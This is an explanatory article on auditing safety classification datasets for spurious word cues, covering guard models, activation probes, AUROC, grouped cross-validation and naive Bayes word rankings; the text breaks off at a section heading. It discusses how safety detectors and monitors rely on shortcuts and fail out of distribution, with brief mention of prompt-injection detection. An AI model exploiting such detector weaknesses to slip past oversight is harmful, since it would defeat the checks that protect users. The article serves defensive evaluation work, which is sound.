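# Spurious word cues in safety classification datasets: finding and removing them with bag-of-words classifiers

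## Safety detectors, their datasets and the words that give labels away

A safety classification dataset is a collection of texts, each labelled for some safety property, such as harmful or harmless, high-stakes or low-stakes. AI developers use these datasets to build and test detectors, which are systems that assign such labels to new text, usually to screen what people type into a language model and what the model writes back. The labels should depend on what the texts mean, but a program can often predict them from superficial features such as individual words. For example, if most of the harmless texts in a dataset came from office email, the word "regards" predicts harmlessness, and a detector that has learned little else will score well on the dataset but perform badly in use. A quick way to find such words is to train a classifier on word counts alone, without word order or grammar,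 so that it can predict labels only from vocabulary.

Some of the datasets are very large, and language models wrote or labelled much of their content. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, part human-annotated and part synthetic. Several Qwen language models voted on the labels that people had not supplied. Developers often test on the same few public datasets. *GLiGuard* (2026) scores detectors of harmful prompts on five of them (OpenAI Moderation, Aegis 2.0, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and WildGuardTest), and the Qwen Team used the same five plus two more. A quirk in one of these datasets therefore affects many published scores.

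### Guard models, probes and prompted models

A guard model is a language model trained further to judge whether a text is safe. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on Polish-language detectors, credits Meta's Llama Guard of 2023 with pioneering the approach. The model receives a list of harm categories along with the conversation and generates its verdict as text. Qwen3Guard, for instance, outputs "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and names the category of harm. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models, of which only three generate any explanation, while the other fifteen give the user a label without indicating what in the text produced it.

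A probe is far smaller. When a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on those activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest version, the linear probe. For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ at one chosen layer, the score is

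$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Training adjusts w, along with a constant, until the scores fit the labels in the dataset as closely as possible. A logistic function squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the system raises a flag when the result passes a chosen threshold. Because the language model computes its activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing to run. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the saving at about a million-fold against medium-sized language models doing the same job, and Google DeepMind now runs probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini.

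The third option, a prompted language model, needs no training on a safety dataset. The developer writes an instruction, appends the text, and reads the model's answer. McKenzie and colleagues found that models often refused to respond to unpleasant material, so they supplied two continuations, one calling the text high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and computed a score from the model's relative likelihoods for the two. Specialised detectors are now commonly compared with general-purpose models. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, includes GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its baselines. Developers also use the methods in sequence. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent about 8% of texts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave a lower error rate than either alone, though with wide error bars.

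A guard model or a probe can learn in training to rely on words that correlate with the labels by accident. A prompted model cannot learn this from a dataset it was not trained on, but it may still respond to the same words for other reasons. If it does, a test set in which those words correlate with the labels will make it look more accurate than it is.

### Accuracy, false positives and AUROC

Suppose a detector of high-stakes messages gives two high-stakes messages scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two low-stakes messages scores of 0.6 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the messages at 0.9 and 0.6. Accuracy is the share of all messages that it classifies correctly, here two out of four. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples (the low-stakes messages) that it flags, here one out of two. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases accuracy to three out of four and lowers the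 false positive rate to zero, although the detector's scores stay the same.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, takes the threshold out of the matter. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Two positives and two negatives make four pairs:

| High-stakes score | Low-stakes score | High-stakes message ranked higher? |
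|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

An AUROC that looks excellent can go with a disappointing detector. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged about 0.92 on datasets from outside their training source, yet at a threshold that held the false positive rate to 1%, the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language model they tried caught 55%. For a service where almost all the traffic is harmless, the low end of the false positive rate is where the detector has to work, since even 1% of harmless messages is a lot of messages. (Papers on guard models mostly report F1 instead, which combines the share of flagged texts that deserved a flag with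 the share of harmful texts that got one. It depends on the threshold, and there is no way to convert it into an AUROC.)

### What a random split cannot show

The usual way to test a detector is to shuffle a dataset, train on one part and score the detector on the rest. This guards against memorisation, because the test texts are new, but not against the writing habits of whoever made the dataset. If one author wrote all the harmless examples and often used a certain word, shuffling puts that word in both parts with the same label.

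*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No number of extra pictures from the same source could have distinguished these rules. That requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a source, or of a kind, that played no part in training.

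To test safety detectors, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts, about 105,000 texts, and trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out texts from the same sources, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.997. When Fomin instead left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one, the pooled AUROC fell to 0.912. Part of the drop arose because six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so anything that gave away the source of a text also gave away its label. A separate classifier could identify the source with up to 96.6% accuracy. This does not explain the whole drop, because a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained on datasets that contained both classes. Some of the drop may also have come from left-out datasets containing types of attack unlike the others,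 which would be harder to detect even for a detector that did not rely on spurious cues.

### Cues, confounding words and shortcuts

McKenzie and colleagues published some of the words that gave away the labels in the dataset for their probes. They had GPT-4o write thousands of high-stakes and low-stakes messages that someone might plausibly send to a language model. The words that best predicted the high-stakes label included "crisis", while those that best predicted the low-stakes label included "minor" and, more surprisingly, "whiskers".

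All three are lexical cues, which are words or short phrases whose presence helps to predict the label in a given dataset. Whether a word or phrase is a cue depends only on counts, so anyone with the data can check it.

A confounding word predicts the label because of how the dataset was made, not because of the property that the label names. "Whiskers" is a clear example. A question about a cat can be idle, or it can concern an animal that has just swallowed antifreeze, but GPT-4o presumably wrote about pets when it was instructed to produce low-stakes text. "Minor" is a subtler case. A model told to write something unimportant may simply say that it is unimportant, whereas people in real trouble do not reliably say how serious it is. McKenzie and colleagues report that phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes misled their probes even when the situation was serious. "Crisis" is harder to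 classify. Crises do tend to be high-stakes, so some of the word's predictive power is legitimate, but GPT-4o may also have used it far more often than people do. Word counts alone cannot settle such cases, because they do not show why a word predicts the label.

A shortcut is a decision rule used by a detector that works on the dataset but fails where the cue no longer predicts the label. Finding confounding words in a dataset does not by itself show that a particular detector relies on them. Changing the text gives more direct evidence. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but the classification flipped when they deleted the word "emergency".

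Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, produced the effect on purpose. They added the word "honestly" to Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses so that it appeared in none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. Then they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the rating. Its accuracy was 63.4% on test reviews with the same pattern, but 36.4% when the pattern was reversed so that "honestly" went with one star. In a version with four emotion labels, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%, which is worse than picking a label at random. Few natural datasets contain a cue this strong, and BERT is an old model, so these figures show what a single irrelevant word can do in a bad case, not the typical loss. Zhou and colleagues also tested larger models from the Llama family and found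 that size did not ensure robustness.

### Where the audit came from

The practice of checking a dataset with a deliberately limited classifier became well known in 2018, through work on natural language inference. In that task, each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For the Stanford dataset SNLI, crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs from the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI labels right, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of the more varied MultiNLI dataset, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35%. In *Hypothesis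 Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a neural network that also saw only the hypotheses. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten datasets. They note that Bill MacCartney had already tried a bag-of-words model on earlier inference data in 2009. In the SNLI hypotheses they tabulated, "nobody" went with contradiction in all 52 occurrences and "sleeping" in 88% of 108, apparently because the quickest way to contradict a caption about people doing something is to write that nobody is there or that they are asleep. Gururangan and colleagues also tested three leading inference systems on SNLI. The best scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the items that their simple classifier had labelled correctly and 72.7% on the rest.

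*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the test on hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers, and finds that these also contain patterns that give away the label. One of the classifiers it uses is naive Bayes on single words. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns. This is a problem for safety work, where much of the data now comes from language models.

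The older hypothesis-only result is easier to interpret than a word-only score on a safety dataset. A hypothesis alone should reveal little about whether an unseen premise supports it, so a high score from the hypothesis alone is suspicious. Poliak and colleagues did allow exceptions, since one can guess without any premise that a campaign is not sentient. A word-only classifier on a safety dataset uses words from the entire text, and some of them, such as "bomb", are legitimately related to harm. A sound dataset can therefore produce a high word-only score, so one has to check which words produced the score to judge whether the dataset is sound.

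## Training a word-only classifier and reading its weights

An auditor first splits each text into words, builds a vocabulary, and counts how often each vocabulary word appears in each text. The auditor then fits a classifier to the counts, tests it on held-out texts, and ranks the words by how strongly they favour one label. The arithmetic is simple enough for an ordinary laptop, but several small choices in these steps can inflate the test score or put the wrong words at the top of the ranking.

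A made-up dataset will serve as the running example. It contains 100 high-stakes and 100 low-stakes messages, and four of its words occur in the following numbers of messages:

| Word | High-stakes messages | Low-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|
| minor | 2 | 30 |
| crisis | 25 | 5 |
| permission | 10 | 10 |
| whiskers | 0 | 4 |

### From text to counts

Tokenising a text means splitting it into units, here words. A common method is to lowercase the text and treat each unbroken run of letters or digits as one word. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) built its word-only classifiers with CountVectorizer, from the Python library scikit-learn. CountVectorizer's default settings discard punctuation and one-letter words, so "I" disappears and "don't" becomes "don". If real users wrote one class in the first person and a language model wrote the other as general questions,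 those defaults would remove a useful cue.

The vocabulary is the list of distinct words in the training texts. Each text becomes a list of counts, one for how often each vocabulary word occurs in it. Most of the counts are zero. The classifier ignores words that occur only in the test texts because they are not in the vocabulary.

A bag-of-words representation discards word order. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) gives the example of "I like apples but not bananas" and "I like bananas but not apples", which have identical word counts. In a medical message, "stable, not critical" and "critical, not stable" also have identical counts, although only the second describes an emergency.

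Raw counts give a great deal of room to words like "the", which occur in almost every text. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, reduces their weight:

$$\text{tfidf}(w,d) = x_{w,d}\,\ln\frac{N}{n_w}$$

Here x is the number of times word w occurs in text d, N is the number of texts, and n_w is the number of texts that contain the word. In the example, a word found in all 200 messages gets a multiplier of ln(200/200) = 0. "Minor", which appears in 32 messages, gets 1.83, "crisis" gets 1.90, "permission" 2.30 and "whiskers" 3.91. Each occurrence of "whiskers" therefore counts about twice as much as one of "crisis" before the classifier has used any labels. Software often varies the formula. Scikit-learn, by default, adds 1 to the logarithm so that a word found in every text keeps some weight, then rescales each text's list to the same length so that long messages do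 not dominate.

### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Multinomial naive Bayes estimates how common each word is within each class. For a word w and a class c, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{w,c} = \frac{n_{w,c} + \alpha}{\sum_{v}\left(n_{v,c} + \alpha\right)}$$

where the numerator contains the number of occurrences of w in texts of class c, and the denominator adds up the same quantity over every word v in the vocabulary. The constant α is usually 1, which gives the method the name add-one smoothing. To score a text, the classifier compares the two classes:

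$$s(d) = \ln\frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{low})} + \sum_{w} x_{w,d}\,\ln\frac{\hat\theta_{w,\text{high}}}{\hat\theta_{w,\text{low}}}$$

A positive score means the classifier labels the text high-stakes. The first term reflects how common the two labels are in the training data and is zero when they are equally common. The logarithm inside the sum is the word's weight. The method is called "naive" because it adds these weights as if words occurred independently of each other within a class.

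If no message in the example repeats any of the four words, and the two classes contain the same total number of words, the denominators cancel. The weight of "minor" is then ln((2+1)/(30+1)), or −2.34. The weight of "crisis" is ln(26/6), or 1.47, that of "permission" is 0, and that of "whiskers" is ln(1/5), or −1.61. A message that contains both "minor" and "crisis", and whose other words are neutral, scores −0.87. This score corresponds to a 30% probability of being high-stakes, so the classifier labels the message low-stakes. Without the added 1, "whiskers" would have a weight of minus infinity, and the classifier would label any message containing it low-stakes, regardless of the other words.

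Logistic regression starts from the same counts, or from TF-IDF values, but chooses all the weights together:

$$P(\text{high}\mid d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(b+\sum_w \beta_w x_{w,d}\right)}}$$

The fitting procedure looks for the constant b and the weights β that minimise

$$-\sum_{d}\ln P(y_d\mid d) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{w}\beta_w^2$$

where y_d is the true label of text d. The first part is large when the classifier gives the true labels low probability. The second part, the regularisation penalty, is large when the weights are large, and λ sets how much that matters. Without the penalty, "whiskers" causes trouble again. All four messages that contain it are low-stakes, so making its weight more negative always improves the fit slightly, and no finite value is best.

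Either naive Bayes or logistic regression will do for an audit. Wang and colleagues chose naive Bayes. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) used logistic regression with TF-IDF as a baseline for detecting attempts to override a language model's instructions, because it showed how much of the signal came from wording alone. Naive Bayes computes a word's weight from that word's counts and the class totals, so the weight is easy to check by hand. Logistic regression takes account of words that occur together, which often improves its predictions but makes individual weights harder to interpret.

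### Holding out whole groups

Cross-validation is the standard way to score a dataset of modest size. The auditor divides the texts into five parts, called folds, trains a classifier on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been scored. Every text then has a score from a classifier that did not train on it, and the auditor can compute AUROC or accuracy from those scores.

Assigning messages to folds at random can produce a misleading score when the texts are not independent. Suppose that the 25 high-stakes "crisis" messages in the example are really five prompts, each in five rewordings. The chance that a message's four other rewordings all land in its fold is 1 in 625, so nearly every test message will have a rewording in the training data with the same label. The classifier can match the two by the name of a town or a medicine, which is unrelated to both the stakes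 and the dataset's general vocabulary. A high score would then mainly reflect repetition in the dataset.

Keeping related texts in the same fold reduces leakage between training and test data. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) ran a word-only check on public safety datasets, using TF-IDF on single words and word pairs. They grouped the five folds by each dataset's own key, such as a conversation or template identifier. They excluded one dataset from the study, a set of questions testing sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user). Its questions were all built from a single template, and they measured train-test label leakage of 53.6%. Grouping can also leave a fold with only one label, and such a fold has no AUROC because AUROC compares positive examples with negative ones. Of the 26 remaining datasets, 12 had fewer than five folds that could be scored, or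 produced no score at all.

The choice of group depends on the question. If a dataset contains several messages from each conversation, grouping by conversation prevents the classifier from recognising participants and topics from training. If a script filled in templates, grouping by template shows whether the vocabulary also predicts labels for templates absent from training. Grouping by source is the most demanding choice because it tests whether the cues carry over to data that someone else made. It can also hide cues specific to one source. If one language model wrote the whole dataset and used "minor" in low-stakes messages throughout, an auditor can find that quirk only by testing within the source. Folds grouped by template would expose it, while a test on a different source might show no effect.

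A random split is still useful for comparing the word-only classifier with a published detector that was scored on one. Using the same split makes the comparison fair because both scores benefit from the same repetition. Reporting the random and grouped scores together also shows how much of the random score came from near-duplicates.

Leakage can also lower the AUROC when a dataset consists of minimal pairs, in which a harmful text and its harmless twin share nearly all their words. If the harmful twin is in the training data and the harmless one is in the test data, the classifier learns to associate shared words such as "printer" and "notes" with harm, and then misclassifies the harmless twin. This can push the AUROC below 0.5 and hide real cues. Wu and Wei kept both twins on the same side of every split in the paired request datasets they built.

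Every step that learns from the data belongs inside the training folds, including building the vocabulary, computing the TF-IDF multipliers and choosing λ. The worst mistake is to select the most predictive words using all the labels and cross-validate afterwards. With thousands of candidate words, some will match the labels by chance across the whole dataset, including the test folds. Selecting those words means the score will look good even if the labels are random.

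Finally, a single split of a small dataset gives a noisy measurement. Akinrele and Gowda trained on 694 prompts, tested on 149, and repeated this with three random splits. The AUROC of their word-only classifier had a standard deviation of 0.016 across the splits, but the share of attacks it caught at a false positive rate of 1% averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Each test set had 40 benign prompts, so a rate of 1% allowed no false positives, and the result depended on the score of the highest-scoring benign prompt.

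### Ranking words by ratio and by evidence

Once the auditor knows from the score that vocabulary predicts the label, the next step is to find the words responsible. The obvious way to rank them is by the size of their naive Bayes weights, which in the example gives "minor" (2.34), "whiskers" (1.61), "crisis" (1.47) and "permission" (0). This ranking oddly puts "whiskers" above "crisis", even though the evidence against "whiskers" comes from only four messages.

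A different statistic takes the number of messages into account. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed testing each word with

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry the label in question, and p₀ is the share to expect if the word had no connection with the label. For two equally common labels p₀ is 1/2. (Gardner and colleagues used 1/3 for SNLI, which has three labels, and a dataset with three harmless texts for every harmful one would need 1/4 for the harmful label.) With p₀ at 1/2 the formula reduces to the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum. For "minor" that is 28/√32, or about 4.9.

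| Word | Size of log ratio | z | Chance of so uneven a split, or a worse one, from fair coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| minor | 2.34 | 4.9 | about 1 in 4 million |
| crisis | 1.47 | 3.7 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| permission | 0 | 0 | certain |
| whiskers | 1.61 | 2.0 | 1 in 8 |

The evidence is much stronger for "crisis" than for "whiskers", as the last column shows. If a word has nothing to do with the label, each message containing it is equally likely to have either label, so four such messages will all have the same label one time in eight. In a dataset with 80 irrelevant words that each occur in four messages, about ten should appear under only one label. "Whiskers" might be a true quirk of the generator, as it apparently was for McKenzie and colleagues, but four messages are too few to establish that.

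The z-statistic slightly overstates how unusual the result for "whiskers" is. A z of 2.0 normally corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 22, but the actual chance here is 1 in 8. Gardner and colleagues note that the statistic approximates the coin-toss distribution with a normal curve, which works only when n is large. For words that occur only a handful of times, it is better to compute the exact probability.

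Earlier researchers often ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of a label's frequency among texts containing the word divided by its frequency in the whole dataset. When the labels are balanced, this gives the same order as p̂. A word that occurs once has a p̂ of 1 and ranks at the top, so researchers added frequency cutoffs, which Gardner and colleagues call arbitrary. Add-one smoothing also corrects for rare words, but more mildly. It gives a word that occurs in one message a log ratio of only 0.69, but "whiskers" shows that this correction is not enough.

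Testing a whole vocabulary also requires a stricter threshold than testing one word. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues allowed an error rate of 0.01 across the 28,000 words of SNLI. *CKBP v2* (2023), which describes an evaluation set of plausible and implausible commonsense statements, applied the same test to 3,852 words, ignored words with fewer than 20 occurrences, and flagged 83. If the 200 messages in the example contained 1,000 distinct words, the threshold would be a z of about 4.3, which "minor" exceeds and "crisis" does not. A word that occurs only with one label has a z equal to the square root of the number of messages containing it, so it would have to appear in at least 19 messages to reach this threshold. Falling short of the threshold does not show that "crisis" is harmless, because the correction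 is deliberately conservative and 200 messages is a small sample.

More data changes the picture quickly. With ten times as many messages in the same proportions, the log ratio for "crisis" would rise slightly, from 1.47 to 1.59, while z would go from 3.7 to 11.5. Gardner and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of a biased writer. Imagine that a word really has no connection with the label, but that whoever builds the dataset throws away a fraction r of the texts in which the word appears with the less expected label. The share of the remaining texts with the expected label is then

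$$\hat p \approx \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For "crisis", 25 out of 30 corresponds to an r of 0.8, as if the writer had discarded four in five low-stakes messages that mentioned a crisis. Collecting more messages from the same writer does not change r, so it gives stronger evidence of the imbalance without reducing it.

For the same reason, a very large dataset will have words whose imbalance between labels is statistically significant but too small to help a detector much. In a dataset with as many words as SNLI but only two labels, a word that splits 52 to 48 passes the threshold at roughly 15,000 occurrences. In SNLI, the words with the highest z-statistics for the neutral label were "for" and "to". It is sensible to use z to decide whether an imbalance is real, and then use the log ratio and the number of texts containing the word to decide how much it could help a detector.

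The calculation assumes that occurrences are independent, but related texts violate this assumption. If the 25 high-stakes "crisis" messages were rewordings of five prompts, and all the other messages were unrelated, then counting by prompt would give five high-stakes and five low-stakes prompts containing the word, and z would fall from 3.7 to nearly 0. Repetition within a text can also inflate z. Gardner and colleagues counted every appearance of a word separately, which makes little difference for one-sentence captions. But safety datasets can contain very long prompts that repeat a phrase many times, so it is safer to count texts, and safer still to count groups of related texts.

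### Settings that change the score or the list

Adding word pairs to the vocabulary restores some word order. "Emergency exit" and "emergency room" become separate entries, and so do "not critical" and "not stable". Wu and Wei counted single words and pairs together, as did Akinrele and Gowda, while Wang and colleagues tried single words, pairs and triples. Adding pairs also makes the vocabulary much larger, and most of its entries are rare. Akinrele and Gowda capped theirs at 20,000 terms. When there are more terms than training texts, a weakly penalised logistic regression can fit almost any set of labels, so accuracy on the training texts means very little. Some of the weight that "emergency" would have had on its own also goes to "emergency exit" and its other pairs, so the single word may drop down the list.

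A minimum frequency removes rare words. Wang and colleagues required a term to occur in at least two texts. A minimum of five would remove "whiskers" from the example. A higher minimum usually improves the list of suspicious words, because it removes mostly noise. But it can make the score too low, because a thousand rare words, each weakly correlated with the label, can together predict it well. An auditor can use a low minimum when computing the score and a higher one when printing the list.

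Stop words are common words such as "the" and "of", which many programs remove by default or on request. Akinrele and Gowda kept them, along with punctuation, because they might be cues. Scikit-learn's ready-made English list also includes "not", "never", "serious", "fire" and "system". Removing "serious" and "fire" from a dataset about high-stakes messages, or "system" from a dataset of attacks on system prompts, would hide the kind of word the audit is meant to find.

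A dataset in several languages causes further problems for a word-only classifier. "Crisis" and the German "Krise" are unrelated entries in its vocabulary, so a cue that is obvious in the English texts may go undetected in a small German portion, even if the same generator wrote both. If the German texts happen to be mostly harmful, "und" and "der" become cues for harm. Polish nouns change their endings, so the counts for a single word are spread over "kryzys", "kryzysu", "kryzysem" and other forms. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so scikit-learn's default tokeniser treats everything between two punctuation marks as one word. Almost every "word" then occurs only once, and the score can drop to near chance even in a dataset full of cues. The auditor should run the check separately for each language with a suitable tokeniser, or count short sequences of characters instead of words.

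Changing the strength of the penalty in logistic regression can reverse the ranking. The next table gives the weights that minimise the formula above for the four words in the example, assuming that each message contains at most one of these words, at most once, and that the constant b is zero.

| Word | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| minor | −2.58 | −1.96 | −0.80 |
| crisis | 1.57 | 1.32 | 0.58 |
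| permission | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| whiskers | −2.65 | −1.04 | −0.18 |

"Whiskers" is the most important word in the list under a weak penalty but nearly irrelevant under a strong one. As the penalty strength λ grows, each word's weight approaches half the difference between its counts in the two classes, divided by λ, so frequent words rank higher. TF-IDF counteracts this by multiplying the counts of rare words by a larger factor, which lets a rare word have a large effect with a small weight. Neither ranking is the correct one, and a list of top words from logistic regression is hard to interpret unless the auditor also gives the penalty and the raw counts.

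Logistic regression splits weight among correlated words. Suppose "hotline" appeared in exactly the messages that contain "crisis", so that the two columns of counts were identical. With λ at 1, each word would get a weight of 0.72, instead of the 1.32 that "crisis" gets alone, and both would rank below "whiskers". A theme spread across twenty related words can therefore disappear from the top of the list while still strongly affecting the classifier's predictions. Naive Bayes makes the opposite error of giving both words their full weight, which doesn't change the ranking but counts the same evidence twice and makes the classifier overconfident. A word's log ratio and z do not depend on the other words in the vocabulary (as long as the two classes contain equally many words), so they are a useful check on the logistic regression weights.

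### What a high score proves

A high word-only score shows that vocabulary is enough to predict the label in this dataset, at least for new texts like those in the held-out folds. This already weakens the dataset as a test set. If word counts alone reach an AUROC of 0.95, a detector's score of 0.95 on the same texts is no evidence that it does more than count words.

Whether the detector actually relies on word counts needs a separate test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of language models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, notes that researchers usually test this with new examples in which the cue suggests the wrong label, or with examples by annotators whose writing habits were absent from the training data. The study uses a tighter test. It edits the record of an agent's run to move one cue while leaving the error in place, so any change in the model's answer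 must come from the cue. The same question arose in natural language inference after the hypothesis-only results. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger asked in 2022 whether models trained on both sentences were ignoring the premise, and they too proposed testing this with altered examples.

Similar scores are weaker evidence that a detector relies on surface patterns. Wang and colleagues found that naive Bayes was nearly as accurate as their probes, and took this as a sign that the probes might depend on such patterns. It might equally mean that the task could be solved easily in several ways. If the words and the meaning indicated the same label, a detector that understood every text would also agree with a word-only classifier most of the time. The natural next step is to edit the texts, as Wang and colleagues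 did.

A high score does not prove that the words are spurious, since some may have a legitimate connection with the label. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that above-chance performance on a restricted input does not reveal what the cue is. Gardner and colleagues take a stricter view. They hold that in a test of language understanding, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because no word should determine the label alone. Their statistical test assumes this, so it treats an even split of labels as the only acceptable result. An auditor can use the z-statistic without accepting the assumption, but then a large z means only that a word predicts the label.

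### What a low score leaves possible

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, used an artificial dataset to show that a classifier given only part of the input can score low even when the dataset contains a spurious pattern. They used six code words and put one in the premise and one in the hypothesis of each item. The combination determined the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Each code word occurred equally often with every label, so a classifier given only one sentence could do no better than chance. A classifier given both sentences could reach 100% by memorising the nine combinations, without learning anything about entailment.

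Naive Bayes or logistic regression on single words would also fail on this dataset, even with both sentences as input, because both methods add up a separate contribution from each word, and here every contribution is zero. Adding word pairs as features would not help if other text separated the code words, because the usual method counts only adjacent words. A neural detector can easily learn combinations of distant words.

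Feng and colleagues also found a naturally occurring case in SNLI. A BERT-based classifier labelled 70.1% of items correctly from the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the classifier now solved about 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. One such noun was "camera". Children who look at cameras in photo captions are usually smiling, so "camera" together with "the young boy is crying" suggested a contradiction, though neither would have been enough alone. The effect is modest, but many people had already searched SNLI for cues.

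Spurious cues can also lie outside the words, for example in formatting. Mansour and Heckel trained classifiers to tell which of two large collections of web text, C4 or FineWeb, a passage came from. The collections had no deeper difference to recognise, so any cue that worked was a quirk of how people had assembled them. A bag-of-words classifier got 63.5% right, about as well as two machine learning researchers did by eye. A small neural network with the full text got 87.4%. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting and retrained the network, it got 72.4%, so layout had supplied a large part of its advantage. An auditor who saw only the bag-of-words score would have thought the collections much harder to tell apart than they were.

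The simplest explanation for a low score is that the audit was too weak. It may have used too few texts, too strong a penalty or a tokeniser that did not suit the language. An auditor can test for this by planting a cue, much as Zhou and colleagues did with "honestly". If the classifier misses a word the auditor added to 30 of the 100 low-stakes messages and only 2 of the high-stakes ones, its failure to detect other cues is not evidence that the dataset has none.

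## How word cues enter safety datasets, and how strong they are

Confounding words usually enter safety datasets by accident. People gather or write the harmful texts differently from the harmless ones, and this difference in method affects which words appear in each set.

The strength of a single cue is easy to calculate. Take a classifier that checks for one word and gives a text a score of 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. If the word occurs in a share p₁ of the positive texts and a share p₀ of the negative ones, then

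$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_1 - p_0}{2}$$

because a pair of texts is in the right order when only the positive text contains the word, in the wrong order when only the negative one does, and tied otherwise. In the running example, "crisis" occurs in 25% of high-stakes messages and 5% of low-stakes ones, so by itself it gives an AUROC of 0.60. "Minor", used as a sign of low stakes, gives 0.64, and "whiskers" only 0.52.

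### Harmful and harmless texts from different sources

Few sources contain plenty of both harmful and harmless prompts. Harmful prompts usually come from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, while harmless prompts often come from collections of everyday instructions or from chat logs. Combining two such collections is quick, but it turns differences in wording between them into word cues, including differences unrelated to harm, such as how often people write "please" or use British spelling.

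Even sources of the same general kind can differ recognisably in wording. Mansour and Heckel's bag-of-words classifier distinguished C4 from FineWeb, both collections of general web text, with 63.5% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. The sources of safety data are often much less alike. For example, Akinrele and Gowda built one of their test sets from harmful requests in HarmBench and ordinary instructions in Alpaca, an instruction-tuning dataset. A classifier trained on part of such a set could separate the classes largely by genre.

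Using more sources does not help much unless they supply both labels. Suppose "please" occurs in 10% of the texts from source A and 40% of those from source B, whatever their label. If a share m of the harmful texts comes from A and the same share of the harmless texts comes from B, with the remainder the other way round, then the rate of "please" differs between the classes by

$$(2m - 1)(0.40 - 0.10)$$

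When A supplies all the harmful texts and B all the harmless ones, m is 1 and the difference is 30 percentage points, so "please" alone gives an AUROC of 0.65. When m is 0.75, the difference falls to 15 points and the AUROC to about 0.58. The cue disappears only when m is 0.5, meaning each source contributes equally to both classes.

Many collections fall far short of that. In Fomin's pool, for example, 11 of the 18 datasets had only one label. In Akinrele and Gowda's training pool, AdvBench contributes only harmful prompts, while JailbreakBench contributes both harmful and harmless prompts on similar themes. This mix should weaken the cues but not remove them.

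### Red-team prompts that name their harm

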